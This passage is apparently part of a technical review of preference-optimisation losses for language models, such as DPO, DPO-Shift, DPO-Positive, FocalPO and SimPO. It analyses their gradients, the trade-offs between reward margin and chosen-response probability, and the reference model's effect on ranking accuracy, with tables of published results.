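At f = 2/3, the chosen response gains probability, the rejected one loses some, and the margin grows less than half as much as under DPO. The chosen response gains probability whenever f is below about 0.74, and the margin grows whenever f is above about 0.39. Between those values, a step increases both, so a pair that starts with a reward margin of zero then counts as correct in reward accuracy. At f = 0, the rejected response gains more than the chosen one, although training never acted on it directly.

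For small steps, the theorem is exact only at the start of training. The proof assumes that the factor k is the same for DPO and DPO-Shift, but k contains the sigmoid of the shifted margin, so it usually differs between the two methods once the policy differs from the reference model. The proof also considers each preference pair separately.

### How often do the two goals conflict?

To find the signs of u1 and u2 in practice, Yang and colleagues computed them for the UltraFeedback test set with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, before any preference training. They found a positive u1 in 71.4% of pairs and a negative u2 in 81.7%. (Their appendix calls the 81.7% positive, but that can't be right. A positive u2 requires a positive u1, and only 71.4% of pairs have one.)

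Because of that dependence, the two percentages divide the pairs into three groups.

| Share of pairs | u1 | u2 | Effect of lowering f on the chosen response | Effect on margin growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3% | positive | positive | helps | speeds it up |
| 53.1% | positive | negative | helps | slows it down |
| 28.6% | negative | negative | hurts | slows it down |

The two goals conflict only for the middle group, which contains just over half the pairs. A value of f below 1 improves on DPO in both respects for the first group, and a value above 1 does so for the last group. Yang and colleagues point out the improvement for the last group and suggest choosing f separately for each pair according to the sign of u1. They left that for future work, so their results don't show how much of the trade-off it would remove.

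The averages look less favourable than the counts. With the margin and the chosen log-probability on the same scale, the averages imply that lowering f slightly reduces the margin by more than four times as much as it raises the chosen log-probability. Most of that reduction comes from the rejected response, whose log-probability falls more slowly. But a few pairs with very large gradients could dominate such averages.

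### The sweep over f

The main experiments used Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, both fine-tuned on ordinary chat dialogues. The team then trained each model for one epoch on one of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback or Capybara. They tried fixed values of f from 0.5 to 0.95, then from 0.96 to 0.99, and schedules that steadily raised f to 1 or lowered it from 1.

As f fell, the chosen responses in the test set became more likely and reward accuracy dropped, but very unevenly. At f = 0.9 and 0.95, Llama's reward accuracy and margins on UltraFeedback stayed almost at DPO's level, while its chosen responses were clearly more likely. Even f = 0.99 visibly raised the chosen responses' probabilities and left reward accuracy nearly unchanged. A schedule that lowered f from 1 to 0.75 gave a better balance than a constant 0.75, but its average f was higher, at 0.875, so the comparison doesn't show that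 the schedule itself helped.

For f = 0.95, Yang and colleagues also report a perplexity of 4.475 on the chosen test responses, compared with 18.996 for DPO. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a typical token in a chosen response was about 4.2 times as likely under DPO-Shift. They count this in their method's favour, but perplexity on chosen responses is another measure of the chosen probability, which the method is built to raise. We can learn little from it about the answers the model would write.

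A 5% change in f seems far too small to have such an effect. In the worked example, it changes the chosen response's loss per step only from −0.35 to −0.28. The explanation probably lies in how the loss treats joint falls. Write r_w and r_l for the two rewards, β times each log-ratio. The shifted margin can then be split as

r_w − f r_l = f (r_w − r_l) + (1 − f) r_w.

DPO's margin depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, so it doesn't change when both fall equally. With f = 0.95, a fall of 100 in both lowers the shifted margin as much as a fall of 5 in the chosen log-probability alone. This penalty is small at each step, but it builds up as both log-probabilities keep falling.

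When f is above 1, the second part changes sign, so training can keep lowering the loss by making both responses less likely. When the team trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback with f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. This is one run, but it fits the algebra. The result also shows that the advice to raise f when u1 is negative would be dangerous if applied to a whole dataset in which most pairs have a positive u1.

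The next table gives scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark for which GPT-4o graded the models' answers out of ten.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| f = 0.55 | 6.269 | 6.369 |
| f = 0.6 | 6.169 | 6.331 |
| f = 0.65 | 6.314 | 6.494 |
| f = 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| f = 0.75 | 6.444 | 6.700 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
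| f = 0.85 | 6.644 | 6.775 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |

Low values of f clearly reduced scores. At 0.5, Llama kept only about half of DPO's improvement over the fine-tuned model, and Qwen kept about a quarter. The gains near 1 are much less certain. Llama's best fixed setting beat DPO by 0.23 points, but the next setting up scored 0.29 lower, which suggests that chance alone moves these scores by a few tenths. No fixed value beat DPO on Qwen, although a schedule that raised f from 0.95 to 1 reached 7.044.

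### Is the trade-off fundamental?

The theorem compares single steps within one family of losses, so it can't rule out a different loss that protects the chosen response without a trade-off. A more general argument does show a trade-off, but with training speed.

A small parameter change d changes a pair's policy margin by about d·(s_w − s_l). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most |d| · |s_w − s_l|, and it reaches that limit only when d points along s_w − s_l, which is the direction of DPO's step on a single pair. No other objective, with or without a reference model, can therefore widen the pair's margin more for the same distance moved. When the coupling condition holds, this step lowers the chosen response's probability. Any step of the same length that doesn't lower it must point in a different direction, so it widens the margin less.

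How much less the margin widens depends on the two gradients. In the worked example, the step with f = 2/3 widened the margin by 0.25, compared with 0.55 for DPO's step, but it was also 40% shorter. At the same length as DPO's step, it would widen the margin by about 0.41, which is one quarter less than DPO's. A larger learning rate would therefore recover part of the difference.

The cheapest protection keeps the chosen log-probability exactly constant. To find that step, remove from s_w − s_l whatever part of it lies along s_w. What remains is the part of s_l at right angles to s_w, with its sign reversed. With θ as the angle between the gradients, the margin then grows at the fraction

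|s_l| sin θ / |s_w − s_l|

of the maximum speed. In the example this is 0.88, so keeping the chosen response where it is costs 12% of the speed. DPO-Shift takes this same direction when f is about 0.74. If the cosine were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the fraction would be 0.40, and protection would cost 60%. Pairs with nearly parallel gradients are therefore the expensive ones.

In this argument, distance is the Euclidean length of the parameter change. The steepest direction is different with AdamW. In a batch, a step that gives up some margin on one pair may widen the margins of others.

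The steepest-direction argument gives no reason to expect a method that widens the margin more slowly at first to end with a smaller one. In the three-response example, policy Q reached the same margin as P without lowering the chosen response's probability, so a method that approaches Q may just need more steps.

DPO-Shift's loss can still leave a pair ranked incorrectly. Suppose f is 0.5 and training raises the chosen log-probability by 2 and the rejected one by 3. The shifted margin is then β · (2 − 1.5), which is positive, so the loss on this pair has fallen. But the true reward margin is −β, so the pair counts as an error in reward accuracy. Longer training wouldn't necessarily fix this mismatch, which may be part of why low values of f did badly.

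The reward margin can also shrink without lowering accuracy. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, quadrupling the penalty in N-DPO, a DPO variant, reduced Llama's average reward margin from 3.30 to 3.05, while reward accuracy stayed at about 79%.

### Adding a likelihood term

Another way to protect the chosen response is to keep DPO's loss and add supervised training on that response. The loss becomes L_DPO − α log π(y_w|x), where α is the weight of the new term. Such a term was the subject of an analysis by Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, who write out the gradient: the chosen response now has weight βσ(−M) + α and the rejected one still has βσ(−M), with M as the reward margin. The ratio of the second weight to the first plays the part of f:

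effective f = βσ(−M) / ( βσ(−M) + α ).

With β at 0.1 and α at 1, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, the effective f is about 0.05 when training starts, which is close to plain supervised learning. It then falls further, because σ(−M) shrinks as the margin grows while α stays constant. The version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the added term by the response's length. For a response of 200 tokens, this turns an α of 1 into 0.005 and gives an initial effective f of about 0.91. The same α can therefore adjust the objective slightly or almost replace it, depending on whether the added term is divided by length.

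A DPO step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to s_w·(s_w − s_l), and a supervised step on the chosen response changes the margin in proportion to the same product. The added supervised term therefore narrows the margin on exactly the pairs that need it, those where DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response.

In the worked example, setting α to 0.025 and β to 0.1 gives an initial effective f of 2/3. DPO's part of the step weakens as the reward margin grows, and the two parts cancel at a margin of about 1.7. If the gradients keep their sizes and angle, the margin then stops growing. The pair still counts as correct under reward accuracy.

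Supervised training alone may produce hardly any margin. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compares DPO with fine-tuning on only the preferred responses. The margin largely converged to zero under fine-tuning, while DPO could produce a larger one.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, protects the chosen response only when it needs help. In the notation of Cho and colleagues, it replaces the reward margin inside the DPO loss by

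r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w).

The last term is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once it becomes less likely, r_w is negative and the expression becomes (1 + λ) r_w − r_l. The step then points the same way as a DPO-Shift step with f = 1/(1 + λ), which is 2/3 when λ is 0.5. For each pair, DPO-Positive therefore switches between ordinary DPO and a step that puts less relative weight on making the rejected response less likely.

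The switch restores lost probability but does not raise the chosen response above its starting level. In a toy experiment with four prompts and four possible responses to each, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive kept the chosen probability from falling but hardly increased it for one of the prompts. They also trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. DPO-Positive and DPO with the supervised term each raised the chosen response's probability and lowered the rejected one's, which is consistent with protection slowing training without changing its end point. The supervised version went much further, pushing the chosen responses towards a probability of 1 and moving the model far from the reference. But training for so many epochs on so little data amounts to memorisation,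 and the curves don't measure reward accuracy on new pairs.

### Measured losses of accuracy

The largest reported drops in accuracy come from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, which compares the two methods with DPO on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. All three models trained for one epoch. The table gives reward accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
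|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.73 | 74.71 | 71.12 |
| DPO-Positive | 72.74 | 61.92 | 67.01 |
| DPO with supervised term | 53.18 | 37.67 | 59.14 |

On Llama, DPO-Positive lowers preference accuracy by about 13 points and the supervised term lowers it by 37. The supervised term's score of 37.67% is well below chance (50%), so training raised the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one in most pairs. The row for f = 0 in the worked example shows how this can happen. There, supervised training on the chosen response raised the probability of the rejected one even faster.

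These figures don't establish how much protecting the chosen response lowers accuracy in general, because they use length-normalised rewards, which can change whether a pair counts as correct. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a 300-token chosen response by 6 and that of a 100-token rejected response by 3. The usual reward margin is positive, but the chosen response gained 0.02 per token and the rejected one 0.03, so the pair counts as wrong under length normalisation.

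The researchers also chose their settings by win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of generated answers, so they may have passed over a setting with better reward accuracy. They list the values they searched for DPO but none for the weight of the supervised term or the DPO-Positive penalty. The Llama run with the supervised term looks broken in other ways too. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval's second version was 4.1%, compared with 25.1% before preference training. For the first version, the paper reports a win rate for this combination of 76.43% in one table and 93.52% in another.

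The loss of accuracy was less consistent on data from other sources. On pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, DPO-Positive was almost as accurate as DPO with Llama and slightly more accurate with Mistral and OLMo. On HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, it was 8 to 13 points less accurate than DPO with all three models.

A lighter supervised term seems to reduce accuracy very little. In their work on reference mismatch, Yuan and colleagues tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 on Llama-3-8B and found the best AlpacaEval result at 0.03. At that weight, ranking accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 55.9% for DPO. Their loss terms are of similar size at a weight of 0.5, which implies that they averaged the supervised loss over tokens. With that averaging, a weight of 0.03 corresponds to an effective f of at least 0.97 for a 200-token response at the start of training, for either value of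 β they searched. DPO-Shift also lost almost no reward accuracy at such values of f, although the two experiments measured different kinds of accuracy.

### The cost in task quality

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, also describe a "fundamental trade-off", but they measure how much it harms the quality of generated text. They list three effects of DPO: the rejected response's probability collapses, training loses its ability to raise the chosen response's probability, and probability spreads to responses outside the dataset. In a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, the probabilities of the chosen responses rose at first and later declined, while those of the unseen responses increased.

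The paper's explanation rests on derivatives with respect to raw probabilities. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit, while the chosen response's derivative shrinks to zero. These derivatives overstate the imbalance because training doesn't directly adjust the probabilities of whole responses. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size and opposite in sign. The paper's appendix reports derivatives of similar size for individual tokens, although the paper argues that the imbalance still matters for whole sequences.

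As a remedy, Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which gives the chosen and rejected responses separate constants β⁺ and β⁻. It belongs to the same family as DPO-Shift, with f = β⁻/β⁺. They held β⁺ at 0.1 and lowered β⁻ while training a model to write Chinese poems. They scored the poems by fixed rules on features such as line count, rhyme and tone pattern. Quality peaked at a β⁻ of about 0.08, or f = 0.8, and declined below that. They suspect that a very small β⁻ makes training behave like supervised fine-tuning, so the model generalises less well.

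Much stronger protection worked in mathematics, where a β⁻ of 0.01 (f = 0.1) still beat ordinary DPO. At f = 0.8, the gain was only about four problems on a test set of 2,000, with 30.1% of answers earning full marks against 29.9% with DPO. The best f thus depends on the task, and a smaller margin does not necessarily reduce quality.

Cho and colleagues, who ran each setting once, found similarly mixed effects on benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, their small Qwen model scored 27.45% after DPO, 29.04% after DPO-Positive and 26.91% after DPO with the supervised term. On instruction following, both methods beat DPO by about one point at 0.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, DPO with the supervised term scored 0.8 points higher than DPO alone, and DPO-Positive scored 0.3 points lower than DPO alone.

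Another result from Yan and colleagues complicates the case for protection. They used ordinary DPO to train two Baichuan2 models on four versions of a mathematics dataset that differed in the source of the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers lost probability only in the version where the larger Baichuan2 model had written both answers. That version also gave the best results. The smaller model earned full marks on 37.1% of problems, compared with at most 32.9% for the other versions, and the larger model on 47.5%, compared with at most 46.6%. Because the data also differed between versions, the fall in probability may not have helped, but it did not stop these models from learning.

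## How does the reference model limit the ranking of responses?

Ranking accuracy depends on which of the two responses the policy gives a higher probability. If the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one, training can widen the reward margin for a long time without correcting the policy's ranking.

### The loss a pair must reach

Let c be the amount by which the reference model favours the rejected response:

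c = log π_ref(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x).

The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. Since c is the reference margin with its sign reversed, the reward margin equals β times the sum of the policy margin and c. The policy margin is therefore at least zero exactly when the reward margin is at least βc. The loss falls as the reward margin grows, so the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

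L ≤ −log σ(βc).

Chen and colleagues proved this in their 2024 paper on preference rankings. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, and the table gives the loss each pair must reach before the model ranks its two responses correctly.

| c (nats) | Loss needed, β = 0.1 | Loss needed, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.626 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.474 |

When the reference model's error is 1.4 nats, it makes the rejected response about four times as likely as the chosen one. An error of 50 nats is much larger, but over 250 tokens it averages only 0.2 nats per token. Yang and colleagues, in their work on the conditional equivalence of DPO and RLHF, found that the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 47 nats.

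Chen and colleagues describe even mild ranking errors as virtually impossible for DPO to correct. That is too strong at β = 0.1, where correcting an error of 1.4 nats requires only a small fall in the loss. At β = 10, the largest value in their hyperparameter search, correcting the same error would require a loss below one millionth. The difficulty depends on βc, where c is the size of the error in nats, so whether an error counts as mild or severe depends on β.

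With a smaller β, a pair's weight in the gradient falls more slowly as the policy margin grows, though the margin must still grow by c nats. When a pair with c = 50 reaches the right order, its weight is about 1% of its starting value if β is 0.1, and about 75% if β is 0.01. Yuan and colleagues, in their work on reference mismatch, call the early weakening of the gradient "premature satisfaction".

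### What a perfect optimum would get right

The theorem gives the loss that a correct ranking needs, but not the loss that a well-trained policy should have. That depends on how far people agree. Suppose a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, and training uses this true share instead of a single label. The expected loss for the pair is then

−α log σ(M) − (1 − α) log σ(−M),

where M is the reward margin. Its derivative with respect to M is σ(M) − α, so the minimum lies where σ(M) = α, or M = log(α/(1 − α)). Dividing by β and subtracting c gives

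optimal policy margin = (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α)) − c.

The first term is the correction that the raters' votes justify. The optimum ranks the pair correctly when this correction exceeds c, or equivalently when α exceeds σ(βc). With β at 0.1, the raters' agreement must be above 53% for an error c of 1.4 nats, above 73% for 10 nats and above 99.3% for 50 nats. Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs that pass this test the idealised ranking accuracy. This accuracy is the same for RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model.

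Agreement in real preference data is often modest. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites a human agreement rate of 59–68% for UltraFeedback. If that rate is the α of a typical pair, it justifies a correction of 4 to 8 nats at β = 0.1. If it is how often two independent raters pick the same response, it implies an α of 71–80% and a correction of 9 to 14 nats. Both corrections are small compared with a spread of 47 nats.

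Yang and colleagues estimated that, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β at 0.1, the optimal model would still misrank 45.5% of pairs. But the average correction in their calculation was only 0.20 nats. Multiplied by β, that gives a reward gap of 0.02, which would mean that raters chose the better response only 50.5% of the time. It seems more likely that their reward scores were on a different scale from the log-odds that the formula requires.

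The table shows roughly how much this matters. It gives the idealised ranking accuracy, assuming the reference margins are normally distributed with the spread that Yang and colleagues measured and a mean chosen to reproduce their 45.5%.

| β | 3 in 4 raters agree | 999 in 1,000 raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 94% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |

A perfectly optimised policy may correct nearly all of the reference model's wrong rankings or hardly any. With a small β, it corrects them even for contested pairs, because the KL penalty is too weak to keep the policy near the reference model.

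Some errors would remain with any reference model. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every policy misranks at least one of the three pairs. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study a wider class of such conflicts, in which no set of hidden scores reproduces the raters' preferences, and show that a larger model can't remove the resulting loss.

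### The measured gap

Chen and colleagues compared real models with this ideal on validation data from AlpacaFarm, where four raters had judged each pair. They computed the idealised accuracy for five values of β between 0.01 and 10. The table gives the models' measured accuracies and the median idealised accuracy, for log-probabilities averaged over tokens and for whole responses.

| Model | Per token | Ideal | Whole response | Ideal |
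|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |

Chen and colleagues call the difference between measured and ideal ranking accuracy the alignment gap, which ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. The measured accuracies are low, but the ideal ones are probably too high.

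Where all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the losing share to 0.1% to avoid dividing by zero. Four matching votes are far too little evidence for a share that small. If 80% of people prefer one response (α = 80%), four random raters will all pick it 41% of the time. At β = 0.1, an α of 80% justifies a correction of 14 nats, while the 99.9% they assumed justifies 69 nats.

The idealised accuracies for whole responses are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Lowering β can only raise the idealised accuracy, so the median of the five results must be for β = 1. At that value, even a unanimous vote corrects the margin by 7 nats. The fine-tuned model from which Zephyr-7B-DPO started ranked 41.5% of these pairs correctly. For the idealised accuracy to reach 99%, nearly all of that model's errors would have to be smaller than 7 nats, which is implausible for log-probabilities summed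 over whole responses.

Chen and colleagues also measured the fine-tuned models from which the two DPO models started. Comparing the models before and after DPO shows its effect directly, which is more convincing than a comparison with an ideal.

| Test data | Measure | Zephyr, before → after DPO | Tulu 2, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | per token | 49.5 → 50.9% | 51.8 → 51.4% |
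| Anthropic dialogues | whole response | 46.2 → 46.5% | 46.7 → 46.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | per token | 43.9 → 42.5% | 44.4 → 45.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | whole response | 23.5 → 23.4% | 23.4 → 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | per token | 54.5 → 54.3% | 53.2 → 53.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | whole response | 41.5 → 42.1% | 41.9 → 42.1% |

No figure changed by more than 1.4 points, and some fell. With at most 1,000 pairs per dataset, changes of that size could be due to chance. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model ranked all four responses to it in the right order. Zephyr's per-token score rose from 2.7% to 3.5%, still below the 4.2% expected from random ordering.

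### Why training stops before the order changes

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with three random seeds for each model. To track rankings during training, they sorted 1,000 of the training pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the current policy did.

In the Pythia run described in detail, the loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew. Yet at the lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had been corrected. Most of the pairs that the policy ranked correctly at that checkpoint were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. The main results were reported to hold for all three models.

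These late changes show that the gradient is strong enough to reverse many rankings if training continues. Each training pair has a single label, which amounts to assuming that every rater agreed. The loss therefore has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. Unless labels contradicted each other, a sufficiently flexible model would eventually rank every training pair correctly. But this would be memorisation, and the rising validation loss shows that the larger margins no longer help on new pairs.

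Developers have a good reason to stop training early. When raters split three to one, even a perfect policy has an average loss of 0.56 on new labels, not far below the starting value of 0.693. Its reward margin is only 1.1, which is 11 nats of policy margin at β = 0.1. A policy can therefore come close to the best achievable loss without correcting the reference model's large errors.

Chen and colleagues claim that the ideal optimum would rank most pairs correctly, but this holds only for a small β or very strong agreement on the preferred response. They also claim that practical training ends far from that optimum, and their runs support this directly. The reference model determines how much training must change the relative probability of the two responses in each pair to rank them correctly. It is not the only reason that training falls short, because weak generalisation from training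 pairs to new ones would also limit a loss with no reference term.

### How much of the error is length?

Whole-response ranking accuracy depends partly on response length. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response of 200 tokens an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and a rejected response of 150 tokens an average of −1.2. The chosen response is more likely per token, but the totals are −200 and −180, so the model ranks the rejected response higher by 20 nats. At β = 0.1, DPO would have to reduce the loss on this pair to 0.13 to overcome a difference that comes only from length.

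This effect appears to be large in the published figures. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models on Anthropic's dialogues, and all scored between 45.5% and 46.7% on whole responses in the test set. On Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes, the range was 23.1% to 24.8%. GPT-2 did about as well as Mistral 7B, a far stronger model, so the score is a poor measure of how well either recognises a good answer.

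Averaging over tokens removes most of the length effect, but the same 14 models then scored only 49.5% to 52.9% on the dialogues, close to chance. On a synthetic instruction dataset with clearer pairs, the Gemma 7B base model reached 93.1% per token and 76.9% on whole responses without any preference training. The ambiguity of the labels may therefore matter as much as the training method. Chen and colleagues read through individual pairs and found that the hard ones were much longer and that the easy ones usually had a clearly better answer.

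### Measurements since 2024

The models in those experiments are several generations old, but newer reference models still make many ranking errors. Yuan and colleagues measured these errors in three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. The errors became less frequent as the model improved, but a version trained with SimPO, which has no reference term, still misranked about 45% of the pairs.

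Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20% of their data, then ran DPO on the rest. The worsened reference model misranked 53.2% of pairs, and by their estimate the ideal optimum would still misrank 52.9%. At first, DPO increased the share of pairs that had improved on the reference model but remained in the wrong order. This share later fell as some of those pairs moved into the correct order, but many stayed just short of it.

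Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, drew a practical conclusion from the 2024 results. If DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, it may do better to spend less effort on them. With p = σ(M), the probability that the policy's rewards assign to the observed preference, their loss is

L = −p^γ · log p,

and ordinary DPO is the case γ = 0. Differentiating gives the weight on each pair:

p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p).

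DPO's weight is 1 − p. With γ at 0.05, the value in the main FocalPO experiments, FocalPO keeps 93% of DPO's weight at a reward margin of zero, 58% at −5 and almost all of it at +5.

The new factor in FocalPO mainly reduces the influence of extreme cases. This is a smaller change than Liu and colleagues' description suggests, which presents FocalPO as prioritising pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A pair with a reward margin of −2 still has a weight of 0.71, compared with 0.12 for a pair at +2.

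FocalPO also defines "misranked" differently, by the sign of the reward margin, whereas Chen and colleagues used the order of the policy's own probabilities. A pair with c = 50 starts with a reward margin of zero like any other, so FocalPO cannot identify it as hard. It lowers the weight of pairs whose margin has moved in the wrong direction during training, which may include many with doubtful labels.

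The results on generated answers were good. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks, with a correction for answer length on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 48.2% | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | Arena-Hard | 33.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-Base 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.6% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-Base 7B | Arena-Hard | 16.4% | 17.0% | 17.1% |

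A version that gave extra weight to misranked pairs did worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues take this as support for not trying to correct such pairs. The result fits that view, but they didn't report ranking accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether either version changed the order of more pairs.

### Was correct ranking ever the aim?

The KL penalty can leave pairs of responses in the wrong order even at the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues don't count this as a failure of RLHF, and Wills and colleagues make a similar case for DPO. Wills and colleagues argue that reward accuracy is the measure that corresponds to DPO's loss. Their version, contextual preference accuracy, is measured against the raters' true preferences and gives half credit for ties.

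A standard bound from statistics connects contextual preference accuracy to the loss. If a policy's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by e, its contextual preference accuracy is at most √(2e) below the best possible. An excess of 0.02 guarantees an accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best, and 0.0002 guarantees one within 2 points. Ranking accuracy has no such guarantee. Suppose β is 0.1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 50 nats (c = 50), and three in four raters prefer the chosen response. The policy with the lowest possible loss then favours the rejected response by 39 nats.

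This rebuts the claim that DPO fails at its own objective. But contextual preference accuracy still doesn't measure how good answers are, as Wills and colleagues acknowledge, because it can rise while the preferred and rejected responses both become less probable.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) object to both accuracies because neither takes into account that a fixed dataset may consist of responses the model would almost never write. They prove that only a form of win rate respects both the raters' preferences and how often the model produces each response. The 2024 ranking paper by Chen and colleagues, which Zhang and Ranganath co-wrote, had found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together only while the policy stays close to the reference model.

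The order of two responses matters most when the policy is likely to produce them, and in those cases the reference model's error, c, can't be very large. Because no probability exceeds 1, c is at most −log π_ref(y_w|x). If the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of at least 1%, c is below 4.6 nats, and at β = 0.1 a loss of 0.49 is always low enough to rank the pair correctly. An error of 50 nats requires the chosen response to have a probability below e^(−50) under the reference model, which would almost never generate that exact response.

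## What changes when the reference model is removed, improved or used selectively?

Developers have dealt with the reference model's ranking errors in three ways. Some drop the reference model, some choose a better one, and some ignore it on the pairs it ranks wrongly. To compare these changes, write the loss for one pair as

L = −log σ( β · (policy margin − t) ),

where t is a target for the policy margin. In DPO, the target is the reference margin. The other methods replace it.

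| Method | Target t |
|---|---|
| DPO | The frozen starting model's margin |
| No reference model | 0 |
| SimPO | A positive constant, with log-probabilities averaged over tokens |
| Stronger or updated reference | Another model's margin |
| HyPO | The reference margin or 0, whichever is larger |

A pair's weight in the gradient is σ(β · (t − policy margin)), where t is the target margin. The weight is one half when the policy margin equals the target, and it shrinks as the policy margin grows. If the target is −50 nats, the weight falls below one half while the policy still favours the rejected response by almost 50 nats. If the target is zero or more, the weight stays at one half or above until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

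Like the reference margin, the target affects the length of a single pair's step but not its direction. Some of these methods also change the direction by averaging over tokens or adding supervised training.

### SimPO: no reference, a length correction and a fixed margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed the best-known loss without a reference model:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

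where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and γ is the amount by which the chosen reward should exceed the rejected one. For a Mistral 7B model that they had fine-tuned themselves, they set β to 2 and γ to 1.6, which makes the target 0.8 nats per token. The weight then drops to one half only when a typical token of the chosen response is about 2.2 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one.

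SimPO's reward makes reward accuracy equal to ranking accuracy per token, removing the mismatch that remains after DPO training. SimPO's accuracy on held-out pairs was also higher than DPO's reward accuracy. The improvement is much smaller when responses are ranked by their total probability, partly because total probability penalises length and SimPO's reward does not.

The chosen response can still lose probability without a reference model. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, accuracy on held-out pairs rose, but the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate first improved and then declined. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping likelihoods well calibrated, which they leave for future work. This is close to the trade-off seen in DPO, but here a reference term cannot be the cause.

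When γ is large, most of the gap between the two responses has to come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability, unless the model nearly memorises the chosen response. Suppose both responses start at −1.0 nats per token. Opening a gap of 0.8 by raising the chosen response alone would require bringing it to −0.2, which means increasing the probability of its typical token from 37% to 82%. Lowering the rejected response instead can also lower the chosen one through gradient coupling.

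Length normalisation also affects the chosen response directly. SimPO's step points along

s_w − (|y_w|/|y_l|) · s_l,

so the ratio of the two lengths acts like the factor f in DPO-Shift. In the earlier worked example, the chosen response gained probability when f was below about 0.74. SimPO therefore protects it there if it is less than 0.74 times as long as the rejected response. If it is 1.5 times as long, its log-probability changes by −1.03 per unit of step, compared with −0.35 under DPO. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so this correction may often work against them, although gradient sizes also vary with length.

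### Does dropping the reference account for SimPO's scores?

SimPO differs from DPO in three ways, and Meng and colleagues tested several combinations of these changes. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" is the Mistral model they fine-tuned themselves, trained on existing UltraFeedback responses. "Instruct" is the developer's instruction-tuned version, trained on pairs of its own responses.

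| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a fixed margin γ | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Length-normalised DPO and SimPO with γ = 0 have the same form apart from the reference term. Removing that term lowered the score by 4.2 points on the Base model and raised it by 9.2 on the Instruct model, so the effect was not consistent. Length normalisation helped SimPO more consistently. Without it, SimPO scored below DPO on both models and produced long, repetitive text.

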